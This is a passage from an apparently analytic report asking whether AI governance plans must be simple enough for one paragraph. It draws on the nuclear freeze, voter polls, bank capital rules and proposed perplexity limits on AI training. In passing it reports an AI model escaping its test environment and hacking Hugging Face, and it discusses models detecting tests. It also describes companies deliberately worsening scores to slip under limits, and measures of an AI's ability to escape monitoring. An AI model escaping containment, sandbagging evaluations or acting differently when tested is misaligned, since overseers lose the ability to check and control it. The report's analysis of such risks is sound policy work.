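The resolution was more complicated than the slogan because its supporters had to accept an amendment to get it passed. Under the amendment, the freeze would lapse unless the two countries agreed on reductions within a set time. Later that month the House also voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile of the kind a freeze would have stopped. Some members of Congress evidently found it easier to support the freeze in general than to give up a particular weapon.

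President Reagan opposed the freeze, arguing that it would lock in Soviet advantages and that nobody could verify it. The Soviet Union had refused a US proposal for a partial freeze on missiles and bombers in the 1960s for a reason similar to his first, because it was behind at the time. The idea was no harder to understand then, but it failed because stopping suited one side better than the other, as one would expect from the experiments on unequal payoffs.

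Both sides had a point about verification. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and instruments could detect large underground tests, but a warhead factory may look like any other factory from above. Forsberg's supporters answered that a complete halt is easier to check than a numerical limit. Inspectors have to count every missile to enforce a limit of 500, whereas under a halt they need to find only one new missile to prove a violation. A halt on AI training would be easier to check than a limit for the same reason, but only if inspectors can detect the training.

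The freeze never happened. The Senate didn't pass the resolution, and in 1984 Reagan carried 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Instead, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of long treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A total ban is about as simple as a limit can be, but the two governments still needed long protocols, lists of every missile site, and inspectors stationed outside each other's factory gates. The START treaty of 1991, which only reduced long-range weapons, ran to hundreds of pages with its annexes.

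The slogan got millions of people to ask for the same thing at the same time. No arms control treaty had ever done that, and a forty-page proposal surely wouldn't have. The slogan probably also put pressure on Reagan, who opened talks on long-range weapons the same month as the New York march. But his government had been negotiating over shorter-range missiles since the previous November, so the talks had other causes too.

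The slogan deserves much less credit for the treaties. The two governments signed them after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and changed Soviet policy, and the treaties made deep cuts, which a freeze would not have done. Nobody can know for certain whether Gorbachev and Reagan would have gone as far without years of public protest.

A movement for an AI shutdown could hope for a similar outcome, with a plain demand drawing crowds and specialists later writing a long treaty that differs from it. That would be good if the treaty worked, but marchers who had asked for a halt might find that their governments had agreed to a controlled takeoff instead.

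### What voters prefer depends on what else is on offer

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, nearly half of American adults expect superhuman AI within five years, and two-thirds think advanced AI is likely to do significant harm to humanity if companies build it without proper safeguards. Campaigners for a plan can build on this concern, but they still have to persuade people that their plan is the right response.

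In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) survey asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between pairs of policies:

| The choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
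| No local data centre, or one with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centre, or one with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

A ban on more powerful AI is about as plain as a policy can be. It won easily against no regulation but lost by three to one against safety standards. The two questions about data centres make a better comparison because the ban was worded identically in both. Support for the data centre ban fell by 19 points when voters could choose a data centre with rules instead. A plan's support in a poll therefore depends heavily on the alternative offered, however well the plan is worded.

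The standards option was also more detailed. It required companies to take safety and security measures, including guardrails to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and to stop AI from evading human control. It may have been popular because voters like detail, or because standards are milder than a ban and milder options often do well. We can't separate these two explanations using this survey.

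The question's format also mattered. When the AI Policy Institute asked the same voters to agree or disagree with a single statement, that companies must show they can control smarter-than-human AI before building it, 82 per cent agreed and 8 per cent disagreed. That demand is close to the ban that only 21 per cent chose when safety standards were the alternative. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and this one was presented without an alternative. Both figures come from the same thousand people, so campaigners for and against a shutdown could each accurately quote the one that supports their side.

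The demand is also conditional, which may be part of its appeal. Some people who want a pause would rather campaign for the principle that nobody should build a very dangerous AI system than for an immediate halt. Nobody would have to give up anything they are already doing, so the principle provokes less opposition, and it is only slightly harder to explain than a halt. But it puts off the argument about which systems count as very dangerous, which would return as soon as a company said its new model was safe.

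The most popular item in the survey was a "guaranteed off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, with 86 per cent in favour. The question didn't specify a mechanism. An off switch could mean cutting the power to a data centre, withdrawing customers' access to a model or building controls into the chips. Some supporters might object to chip controls if they let a government disable computers their employer depended on. Federal national-security testing of the most capable models, which is more specific about what would be done and by whom, had 59 per cent support.

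*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) shows how a survey can hide the difference between a goal and a step toward it. It measured support for banning advanced AI by averaging people's answers to three statements. The first supported "banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", the second a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems, and the third a global ban on developing sentient AI. Someone who hadn't realised that the first ban would close a data centre in their town might strongly agree with the first statement and strongly disagree with the second, and their average would look like indifference.

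### Does it help to explain how a plan works?

The best evidence on whether explaining a plan increases support for it comes from climate policy. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues surveyed about 40,000 people in 20 countries and showed some of them short educational videos. Videos that explained how climate policies work and whom they affect increased support for those policies, while videos that covered only the damage from climate change did not.

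People's support depended largely on whether they believed a policy would cut emissions, whether it would hurt poorer households, and whether their own household would lose. Voters might well ask similar questions about an AI treaty, such as whether it would stop anyone from building superintelligence, who would lose their job because of it, and whether they could still use the AI tools they rely on. They couldn't learn any of this from a paragraph stating that inspectors will count the chips.

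This is a reason to explain plans, but only weak support for limiting the explanation to one paragraph. A narrator speaking at an ordinary pace says about 450 words in three minutes, more than four times the length of the summaries earlier in this report. The result is also somewhat at odds with the experiments in which people lost confidence in their understanding when they tried to explain a policy themselves. Being told how something works is different from having to work it out, and a campaign will naturally prefer to tell people.

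Campaigns on AI have put much of their effort into describing the danger. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk that July and August. The message that worked across all the groups started with current problems such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and ended with possible catastrophes. This finding is useful for building support for "guardrails" in general. But if AI resembles climate change, vivid accounts of the danger may do little to build support for any particular plan. AI is newer and people know less about it, so the comparison may not hold.

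Explaining the background can also push people toward an answer. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefs people before asking for their views on AI policy. People read in its questionnaire, for example, that some AI programs have "violated regulations, though they were not instructed to do so" and have given incorrect information. This gives them a reason to favour regulation that they may not have had before. They are better informed, but their opinions might have been different if the briefing had opened with diseases that AI could help to cure.

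None of these surveys gave one group a paragraph about an AI plan and another group the full version. The closest study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), varied the contents of proposals. In December 2025, the researchers showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. To keep the comparison manageable, the proposals differed on only three points: whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

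Safety mattered most to people, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put it first than one that put innovation first. Their preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. When people rated the options separately, all of them scored above the middle of the scale, so hardly anything in the proposals put most people off.

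The results for individual countries are less encouraging for either a shutdown or Plan A, since both depend on a deal between the United States and China. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The proposals were about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare rather than superintelligence, and support for international rules was stronger for warfare, so people might feel differently about a technology that could kill everyone. But an American who likes the idea of everyone stopping may like it less on learning that Chinese inspectors would work in a data centre in Virginia, and any honest paragraph about the plan would have to mention them.

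## Is a complicated plan more likely to fail?

A long plan seems more likely to fail because it has more steps that can go wrong. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, and all ten have to succeed. The plan's chance of working is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. To raise that to 80 per cent, each step would need a chance of nearly 98 per cent.

This calculation is correct only if 90 per cent is the chance that each step works once all the earlier steps have worked. If it is the chance of each step considered on its own, the plan's chance of success could be anywhere from zero to 90 per cent. It is 90 per cent if the only threat to any step is a single event that would make all ten fail, such as a war between the United States and China. It is zero if no two steps ever fail together, because the ten separate 10 per cent risks then add up to 100 per cent.

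People who multiply the chances of a long chain of steps often forget that success at one step can make the next more likely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of surviving each one, and so about a 2 per cent chance of winning the nomination. Trump won it. One surprise doesn't prove an estimate wrong, but a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance at the fourth should go up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Governments that had already signed an AI treaty and opened their data centres to each other would likewise be more willing to punish a cheat than today's governments are.

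The calculation also leaves out second attempts. If officials could repeat any failed step once, with the same odds, each step would have a 99 per cent chance of success and the whole plan about 90 per cent. A treaty with a procedure for repairing each failed step is longer than one without it, but on these numbers it is far more likely to work.

### Parts that back each other up

Some parts of a plan are there in case other parts fail. Suppose five safeguards each miss 30 per cent of dangerous AI projects, and any one of them is enough to stop a project. If they miss independently, about 0.24 per cent of dangerous projects (0.3⁵) get past all five. A plan with all five safeguards takes longer to describe than a plan with one, but in this case it is less likely to fail.

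Safeguards are rarely independent, though. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that something disables all of them at once. A project then gets through about 5.2 per cent of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0024), more than twenty times as often as it would if the safeguards were independent.

| Number of safeguards | Projects missed if safeguards are independent | Projects missed with a 5% chance that all fail together |
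|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 5.0% |

The second and third safeguards help a lot in both columns. After the fifth, more safeguards hardly help in the last column, and planners would do better to look for whatever could disable them all. In an AI plan, this might be reliance on test results. Some recent models can tell when they are being tested, and five safeguards that all depend on such a model's behaviour in tests could fail for the same reason.

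An extra safeguard can even cause an accident. The builders of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit added a metal plate late in construction as a safety measure. In 1966 the reactor partly melted because the plate had come loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

So a plan's length is a poor guide to its reliability. It is more useful to ask whether the plan could still succeed if a given part failed. In the MIRI researchers' draft treaty, inspectors count chips and governments interview people who used to work on AI. Interviewees might reveal a secret project that the inspectors missed, so these two parts back each other up. But the treaty needs both its chip limit and its ban on research, because the limit would soon be useless without the ban.

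### What "everyone stops" leaves out

A plan that can be stated in two words can still depend on several things going right. For "everyone stops" to work, the countries that matter have to agree, they have to be able to verify that the others have stopped, someone has to enforce the halt against any country that cheats, and the halt has to last long enough. If each condition has an 80 per cent chance of being met once the earlier ones have been, the chance of meeting all four is 41 per cent (0.8⁴).

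Those numbers are invented. Lifland's estimate implies that a deal has about a 62 per cent chance of surviving five years in good order. Replacing the last 80 per cent with that figure lowers the overall chance to 32 per cent.

A controlled takeoff needs the same four things, and officials must also judge correctly when to raise the permitted level of AI. If they have an 80 per cent chance of judging correctly, the plan's chance of success falls from 41 per cent to 33 per cent. Supporters of a shutdown can fairly claim this advantage only if success means that nobody has built a dangerous AI. If success means eventually reaching safe superintelligence, a shutdown only postpones that judgement, perhaps until the science is better.

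Adding a part to a plan can also make it more likely to work. Suppose the negotiators create a fund to compensate countries that lose money from the halt, and this raises the chance of consent from 80 to 90 per cent. Even if the fund has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing and causing the treaty to fail, the plan's chance of success rises from 41 to 44 per cent (0.9 × 0.8³ × 0.95). The plan now has five ways to fail instead of four and takes longer to explain, but it is slightly more likely to work.

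### Why a crude rule can predict better

A separate argument for simplicity concerns a plan's rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run, rather than its number of steps. A complicated rule may perform worse than a crude one because nobody knows enough to set it correctly. The best-known evidence for this comes from finance.

In August 2012 Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England gave a speech called *The Dog and the Frisbee*, which he wrote with his colleague Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics. It just runs so that its angle of view to the frisbee stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros thought bank regulators had been trying to solve the physics instead of following a simple rule like the dog's. The first international agreement on bank capital, in 1988, was 30 pages long, and the third, in 2010, was 616. By their estimate, a large bank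 that once needed fewer than ten calculations to work out its capital ratio now needed more than 200 million.

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners stand to lose before anyone else does. The simple way to judge whether a bank has enough is the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by everything the bank owns. The complicated way is to weight each asset by its risk before dividing, so that a government bond counts for little or nothing and a loan to a struggling business counts in full. Haldane and Madouros looked at both ratios for about 100 large banks at the end of 2006 and checked which banks failed in the crisis that followed. The leverage ratio helped to predict the failures, but the risk-weighted ratio had no statistically significant relationship with them.

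*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) makes a similar comparison between ways of investing. It compares a crude method, dividing the money equally between all the available assets, with 14 models that use past returns to calculate how to divide it. Across seven sets of data, none of the 14 was consistently better than equal division.

They lost because of overfitting, which happens when a rule matches the accidents in old data as well as the pattern. Suppose a commuter notes how long the bus takes on ten mornings. A simple rule is to expect the average, 30 minutes. A complicated rule with adjustments for rain, the day of the week and the driver can match all ten mornings exactly. But the bus was late on the third morning because a cow was standing in the road, and the complicated rule treats that delay as an effect of the driver. It will wrongly predict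 a delay the next time she drives.

An investor who wants the best way to divide money among 25 assets has to estimate 25 average returns, 25 measures of how much each asset's price varies, and 300 measures of how each pair moves together. Dividing the money equally requires none of these estimates. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with returns like those of American shares, the standard optimising model would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets.

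*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) attributes the poor results of optimised portfolios to estimating future returns from only five or ten years of data. With longer records, or just with sensible guesses, the paper's optimised portfolios beat equal division. So a complicated rule can do better than a simple one if the people who set it know enough.

In AI they often don't. The invented plan with five risk tiers and four forecasts would need sixteen boundaries, one between each tier and the next under each forecast, and nobody has any data on superintelligence. A single cautious limit might well do better. This is an argument against fine adjustments, but not against the five safeguards, because adding a second inspector isn't an attempt to fit old data more closely.

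### What banks do once a rule binds

Before the crisis, most of the world's regulators enforced the risk-weighted capital ratio and ignored the leverage ratio, so banks had much more reason to make the first look good than the second. The leverage ratio may have been informative partly because hardly anyone was trying to improve it. The economist Charles Goodhart had noticed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to collapse once officials use them for control.

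A hypothetical bank has $4 billion of capital, $50 billion in government bonds that carry no risk weight and $50 billion in business loans that count in full. Its leverage ratio is 4 per cent and its risk-weighted ratio is 8 per cent. If the bank sells all the bonds and lends the money to more businesses, it earns more but becomes much riskier. Its leverage ratio stays at 4 per cent, while its risk-weighted ratio falls to 4 per cent, showing the added risk.

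The bank can also cheat on the risk-weighted ratio. Suppose it keeps its bonds, but its own statisticians decide that the loans are half as risky as everyone thought. The ratio doubles to 16 per cent although nothing about the bank has changed. This is a realistic worry because regulators let many large banks use their own models. Behn, Haselmann and Vig found in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022) that German banks' models systematically underestimated how many borrowers would default.

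International rules now use both ratios. A bank needs capital of at least 3 per cent of its total exposures and, on a somewhat broader definition of capital, 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. With $4 billion of capital, this bank can hold no more than about $133 billion of assets, however low its statisticians set the weights. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, studied European banks and found that those constrained by the leverage ratio took slightly more risk, but that their extra capital more than offset this.

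A regulator who had to fit the rules into one plain sentence would probably have picked one ratio or the other, and banks would have exploited whichever it was.

### A speed limit for AI

Late in 2026 the leading AI companies began to have the same argument about their own technology. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed judging AI progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This yardstick is about as simple as the leverage ratio.

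At each point in a passage, a language model gives a probability to every chunk of text that might come next. Its penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the chunk that actually comes next. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. The average penalty is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between ten equally likely chunks. Lower scores are better. Developers measure them after pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns from an enormous amount of text.

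Pachocki argues that most of what AI can do comes from this one process, so a single number should track progress in general ability. He expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI has improved by some definite standard.

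Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built on the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

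This plan is easy to explain in a plain paragraph. AI companies agree on how good at predicting text a model may be, nobody builds a better one until people can monitor such a system, and then the companies raise the limit. But Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The plan "everyone stops" has much the same gaps. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy, "though thankfully brief", way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh on a first proposal, but it is fair to say that much of the plan's brevity comes from what Altman and Brockman haven't decided.

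### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published his company's scores and a reply to the proposal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes it and calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

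One problem with a limit on loss is that it misses everything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems and writing working code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's essay, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on the combined ability score that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored 137 for ability and o3 scored 149.

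The same gap shows up over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, though they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was in the later stages of training, so someone who watched only perplexity would have concluded that there was almost none. Scores have improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may be a better guide now.

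Kaplan also objects that a company could spoil its score on purpose. The loss is informative as long as developers want it to be low, as they normally do. Under a limit they would want it to look high, and it is much easier to do badly on a test than to do well. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a company could change its training so that the loss got worse but the model didn't, at almost no cost, whereas a bank has to find some real capital to satisfy the leverage ratio.

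Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a perplexity limit might be easy to game. They say a developer could surely build an extremely capable model without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict words containing Z poorly, which would raise its average penalty on the test passage, but it could still design a weapon. They still consider a perplexity limit harder to game than a company's promise to write a convincing argument that its model is safe, because a limit at least involves a definite number.

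Companies can also get different scores without cheating. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models divide text into more chunks per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total penalty of 105, but the first divides it into 140 chunks and the second into 160. Their average penalties per chunk are 0.75 and 0.66. With a limit of 0.70, the second company would have to stop while the first could continue. Dividing by the number of letters instead of chunks would fix this problem, but it would add another sentence to the rule.

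Kaplan's last objection is that if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty exercises contributed to some recent incidents. The bank in the earlier example did something similar when it sold its safe bonds and made risky loans. In both cases, the rule controls one source of danger but gives people a reason to move toward a worse one. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the time under a limit to look for better training methods, so that they would be ready to move fast once it rose.

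### One number or several

Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues note that he had already listed several problems with perplexity, including that it doesn't account for advances outside pretraining. People who retell the idea as a speed limit can easily leave out the other measurements, and without them Kaplan's first objection is very hard to answer.

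Kaplan wants to keep perplexity as a measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues also think perplexity limits could be part of a good system for slowing AI down. They think a simple version, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months, would be good but worse than other proposals. Like the bank regulators, both sides are moving toward using a crude measure alongside more detailed ones.

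Using four measures instead of one can make a rule safer or less safe, depending on whether a company has to stop when any one of them reaches its limit or only when all four do. A summary could easily drop that detail. Suppose each measure has a 70 per cent chance of identifying a dangerous model, independently of the others. A single measure would miss 30 per cent of dangerous models. The "any" rule would miss only 0.8 per cent (0.3⁴), while the "all" rule would miss 76 per cent (1 − 0.7⁴). Companies would still have a reason beyond self-interest to argue for the "all" rule, because if each measure also raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of harmless models, the "any" rule would block 34 per cent of them.

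It is also doubtful that the four measures are independent. A company willing to spoil its perplexity score could also train its model to do badly on ability tests. If every company measures itself, one dishonest company can defeat all four measures, so they protect people little better than a single measure would. An outside check would help more than a fifth measure.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses Amodei's five principles for AI legislation, which include a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own improvement, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees. Such an evaluator would have a fair chance of noticing that someone had removed every Z from the training data.

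## Which sound plans does the test exclude, and which bad ones pass?

People who use the one-paragraph test may reject a sound plan because it is hard to explain, or accept an unsound one because it is easy to explain. A sound plan is one that would probably reach its stated outcome if people carried it out. Any screening method will produce some mistakes of both kinds, but they matter more when they aren't random. Some kinds of sound plan seem especially likely to fail this test, and some kinds of bad plan are especially easy to put into a paragraph.

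### Plans that wait for evidence

Nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how big a lead any country will have, so a sensible planner may want to postpone some decisions. Of Parikh's five plans, "dominance" suits a world in which America has a large lead, while "standardization", with its international inspectors, suits one in which no uncooperative country has a large lead. A planner could combine them by measuring the American lead in 2028, then racing ahead if it is large and inviting inspectors if it is small. This would work in more futures than either plan alone. But a paragraph about it would have to describe two opposite policies, and many readers would be unsure whether the planner wanted to race or cooperate. A plan that depends on three yes-or-no questions can have eight branches, which leaves about twelve words for each in a hundred-word paragraph.

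In 2022, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares praised OpenAI for having an alignment plan and publishing it, although they disagreed with the plan. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same, and a colleague passed on the challenge in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. MIRI explicitly allowed the plans to branch wherever a company expected to resolve a crucial uncertainty later, and didn't ask for them to be short. It argued that a written plan forces a company to put its main assumptions in one place, where people can spot contradictions and notice when new facts undermine those assumptions.

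Some AI companies have since published commitments that branch depending on test results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers name in advance the abilities that would be too dangerous without strong safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The developers also explain how test results will affect their decisions about building or releasing a model. In one kind of test, novices work through a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers measure how much the model improves their success rate. One sentence can explain that the company will add safeguards before releasing the model if it helps the novices a lot, but a plain paragraph doesn't have room for the framework's other abilities, thresholds and responses.

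"We'll decide later" can also hide the lack of a plan. One commenter on MIRI's post paraphrased OpenAI's approach as an admission that alignment seemed hard, followed by "Let's first build an AI to make us smarter, and then try again." The commenter wanted OpenAI to publish its assumptions, predictions that could prove them wrong, and a procedure for changing course if they failed. This supports the one-paragraph test, because a very short paraphrase was enough to show what was missing. However, a planner who had worked out what to do in each case would need more than a paragraph to answer the commenter.

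### Plans with no central idea

Michael Dickens's *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026) distinguishes between depth-first plans, which follow a single path to safe superintelligence, and breadth-first plans, whose parts depend on different conditions and so can back each other up.

Depth-first plans are easier to tell as a story. Dickens considered Google's plan of April 2025 the best from any leading AI company, and its main path makes a good paragraph:

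> Google builds stronger AI step by step and tests it for dangerous abilities. Once its AI is capable enough to be dangerous, the company adds stricter protections. It also uses AI to help work out how to make more advanced AI safe.

Dickens lists eight conditions and argues that this plan fails if any of them is false. For instance, AI must not improve in unexpectedly large jumps, the tests must reveal dangerous abilities if they exist, and Google must devote enough of its computing power to safety instead of something more profitable. Dickens may be too harsh, since Google also plans to limit the harm that a misaligned model could do, and Dickens gives it credit for this second line of defence. But the paragraph mentions none of the eight conditions, and most readers would probably find it clear and sensible.

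A breadth-first plan is harder to present. Suppose a government inspects data centres, rewards employees who report secret projects, can cut power to any large group of chips, and prepares hospitals for an engineered plague. If someone asked what the main idea was, the government could honestly say only that it is doing four things in case some fail.

Editing can make a layered plan worse. The commenter who criticised OpenAI also complained that the company called certain research important without including any step that would fail without it. That complaint is fair when a plan has a single path, but in a layered plan the safeguards back one another up, so the plan will still seem to work after an editor deletes any one of them. An editor cutting the plan to a hundred words could find a plausible reason to remove each safeguard in turn until only one was left.

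A broad analysis can still end in a simple recommendation. Dickens cites a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher as the broadest published plan. It considers four possible futures and what each would need to turn out well. Barnett and Scher favour building the means to halt AI and then halting it, which Dickens thinks depends on the fewest conditions. Supporters of a plain plan may therefore have considered many possible futures before writing their paragraph, but readers can't tell this from the paragraph.

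### Two plans with the same paragraph

Some plans depend on a technical detail that ordinary readers can't judge. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A limit of 10²⁶ would permit runs more than thirty times as large as the one that produced DeepSeek's V3. A plain paragraph saying that the treaty bans training with "more than a set amount of computing power" would describe either version equally well.

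Suppose the lower limit would prevent superintelligence and the higher one wouldn't. Adding the number to the paragraph wouldn't help most readers, who don't know what an AI trained with 10²⁴ operations can do. So a strict judge would reject both treaties as too technical, and a lenient one would pass both. Even experts would have to keep checking the number as AI advanced.

### Strange ideas and secret ones

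In its challenge, MIRI accepted that companies might have good reasons to be vague about parts of their plans. One was that a public document is a poor place to justify "good-but-weird ideas" that rest on a long chain of reasoning. People who first see a short, unconvincing version of such an idea may dismiss it and then refuse to listen to the full argument.

As an example of a strange idea, a commenter on Dickens's essay suggested that people could write stories about well-behaved AIs, and developers could give those stories extra weight when they train new models. Language models learn from what people write, including about AI, so they might pick up good behaviour from the characters. The commenter expects only a small effect but thinks the idea is cheap and wouldn't interfere with any other plan. It can be explained in a few plain sentences, but reporters would probably still laugh at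 a minister who announced it as national policy. An idea that needs ten pages of justification would do worse, because reporters would stop listening by the second page.

Planners may respond to the test by removing whatever sounds odd. In a MIRI post, a critic of OpenAI noticed that the company's plan didn't explain what it would do with an aligned AGI. The critic suspected that some of the responsible answers might be outside the range of ideas people can comfortably discuss in public. A company that sticks to respectable ideas still has to explain how they would stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. A plan without that explanation is shorter and less likely to offend anyone, so it may do better on the one-paragraph test.

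Other plans need secrets. A company that wants to protect its models from theft can't publish the position of every alarm. MIRI allowed companies to blur the sensitive parts of their plans, and Marius Hobbhahn's *What’s the short timeline plan?* (2025) asks them to publish detailed plans "minus secret information". A plan with secrets can still pass the test, because a paragraph can mention that there are alarms. But readers may reasonably ask how the alarms would stop a thief who works for the company, and the company may not be able to answer without revealing secrets.

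A company with no plan can also claim to have a secret one. Yudkowsky's impression in 2022 was that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, not even a secret one, though MIRI hadn't checked this with them.

### Problems that are hard to explain

A paragraph that must first explain the problem has less room for the remedy. Most people can see at once why a chatbot shouldn't help terrorists. Wei Dai's *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) would call this problem legible, because company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a shared blind spot.

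Dai argues that solving legible problems can do harm. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI while they can see that it has a serious unsolved problem, so each unsolved legible problem gives researchers more time to work on the illegible ones. Suppose researchers need five years to solve the legible problems and eight to solve the illegible ones, and leaders release superintelligence as soon as the legible ones are solved. It then arrives three years before the illegible ones are solved. If extra funding cuts the five years to two, the gap grows to six years. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little or even negative value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

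Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot, Grok. Another thought that powerful people already understand alignment well enough but ignore it because of the arms race and their pursuit of power and economic gain. If so, a solution that requires them to give up less would help more than a clearer explanation. Dai also mentions the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument that people may have to solve some legible problems first to learn how to solve less legible ones.

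These are strong objections to the claim that solving legible problems does harm. But they don't refute the simpler point that some serious problems are hard to explain, which is enough to weaken the one-paragraph test.

Some items on Dai's list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), fit easily into a sentence, such as the danger that the vast power an obedient AI gives people will corrupt them. Others are harder to fit, such as Dai's suggestion that AI could go wrong in so many separate ways that a short pause would be worth surprisingly little compared with a long one.

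Suppose there are ten separate problems, each with a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster if nobody solves it, and researchers solve one a year during a pause. With no pause, the chance of avoiding every disaster is about 0.1 per cent (0.5¹⁰). After five years it is only about 3 per cent (0.5⁵), but it reaches 50 per cent after nine years and 100 per cent after ten. A government that paused for five years would see almost no benefit, and might give up halfway through a plan that was working. "Pause for ten years" fits easily in a plain paragraph, but explaining why five years wouldn't do half as much good takes some arithmetic.

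Dai admits to some hopelessness about making all these problems clear to the people who matter. It might be better to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers understand, so it is very risky to base big decisions only on the problems they do understand. This warning is easy to understand, but cranks can also use it to defend plans that make no sense, by saying they solve a problem too deep for the audience.

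### Bad plans that read well

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fall apart when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they work. Several of the proposals it criticises would do very well on the one-paragraph test. One is "win the race", which is only a slogan until somebody adds a few steps:

> The United States gives its AI companies cheap land and electricity and stops selling advanced chips to China. The companies share what they learn about safety with each other and the government. The United States builds AI as capable as people a year before anyone else, and so decides how the world uses it.

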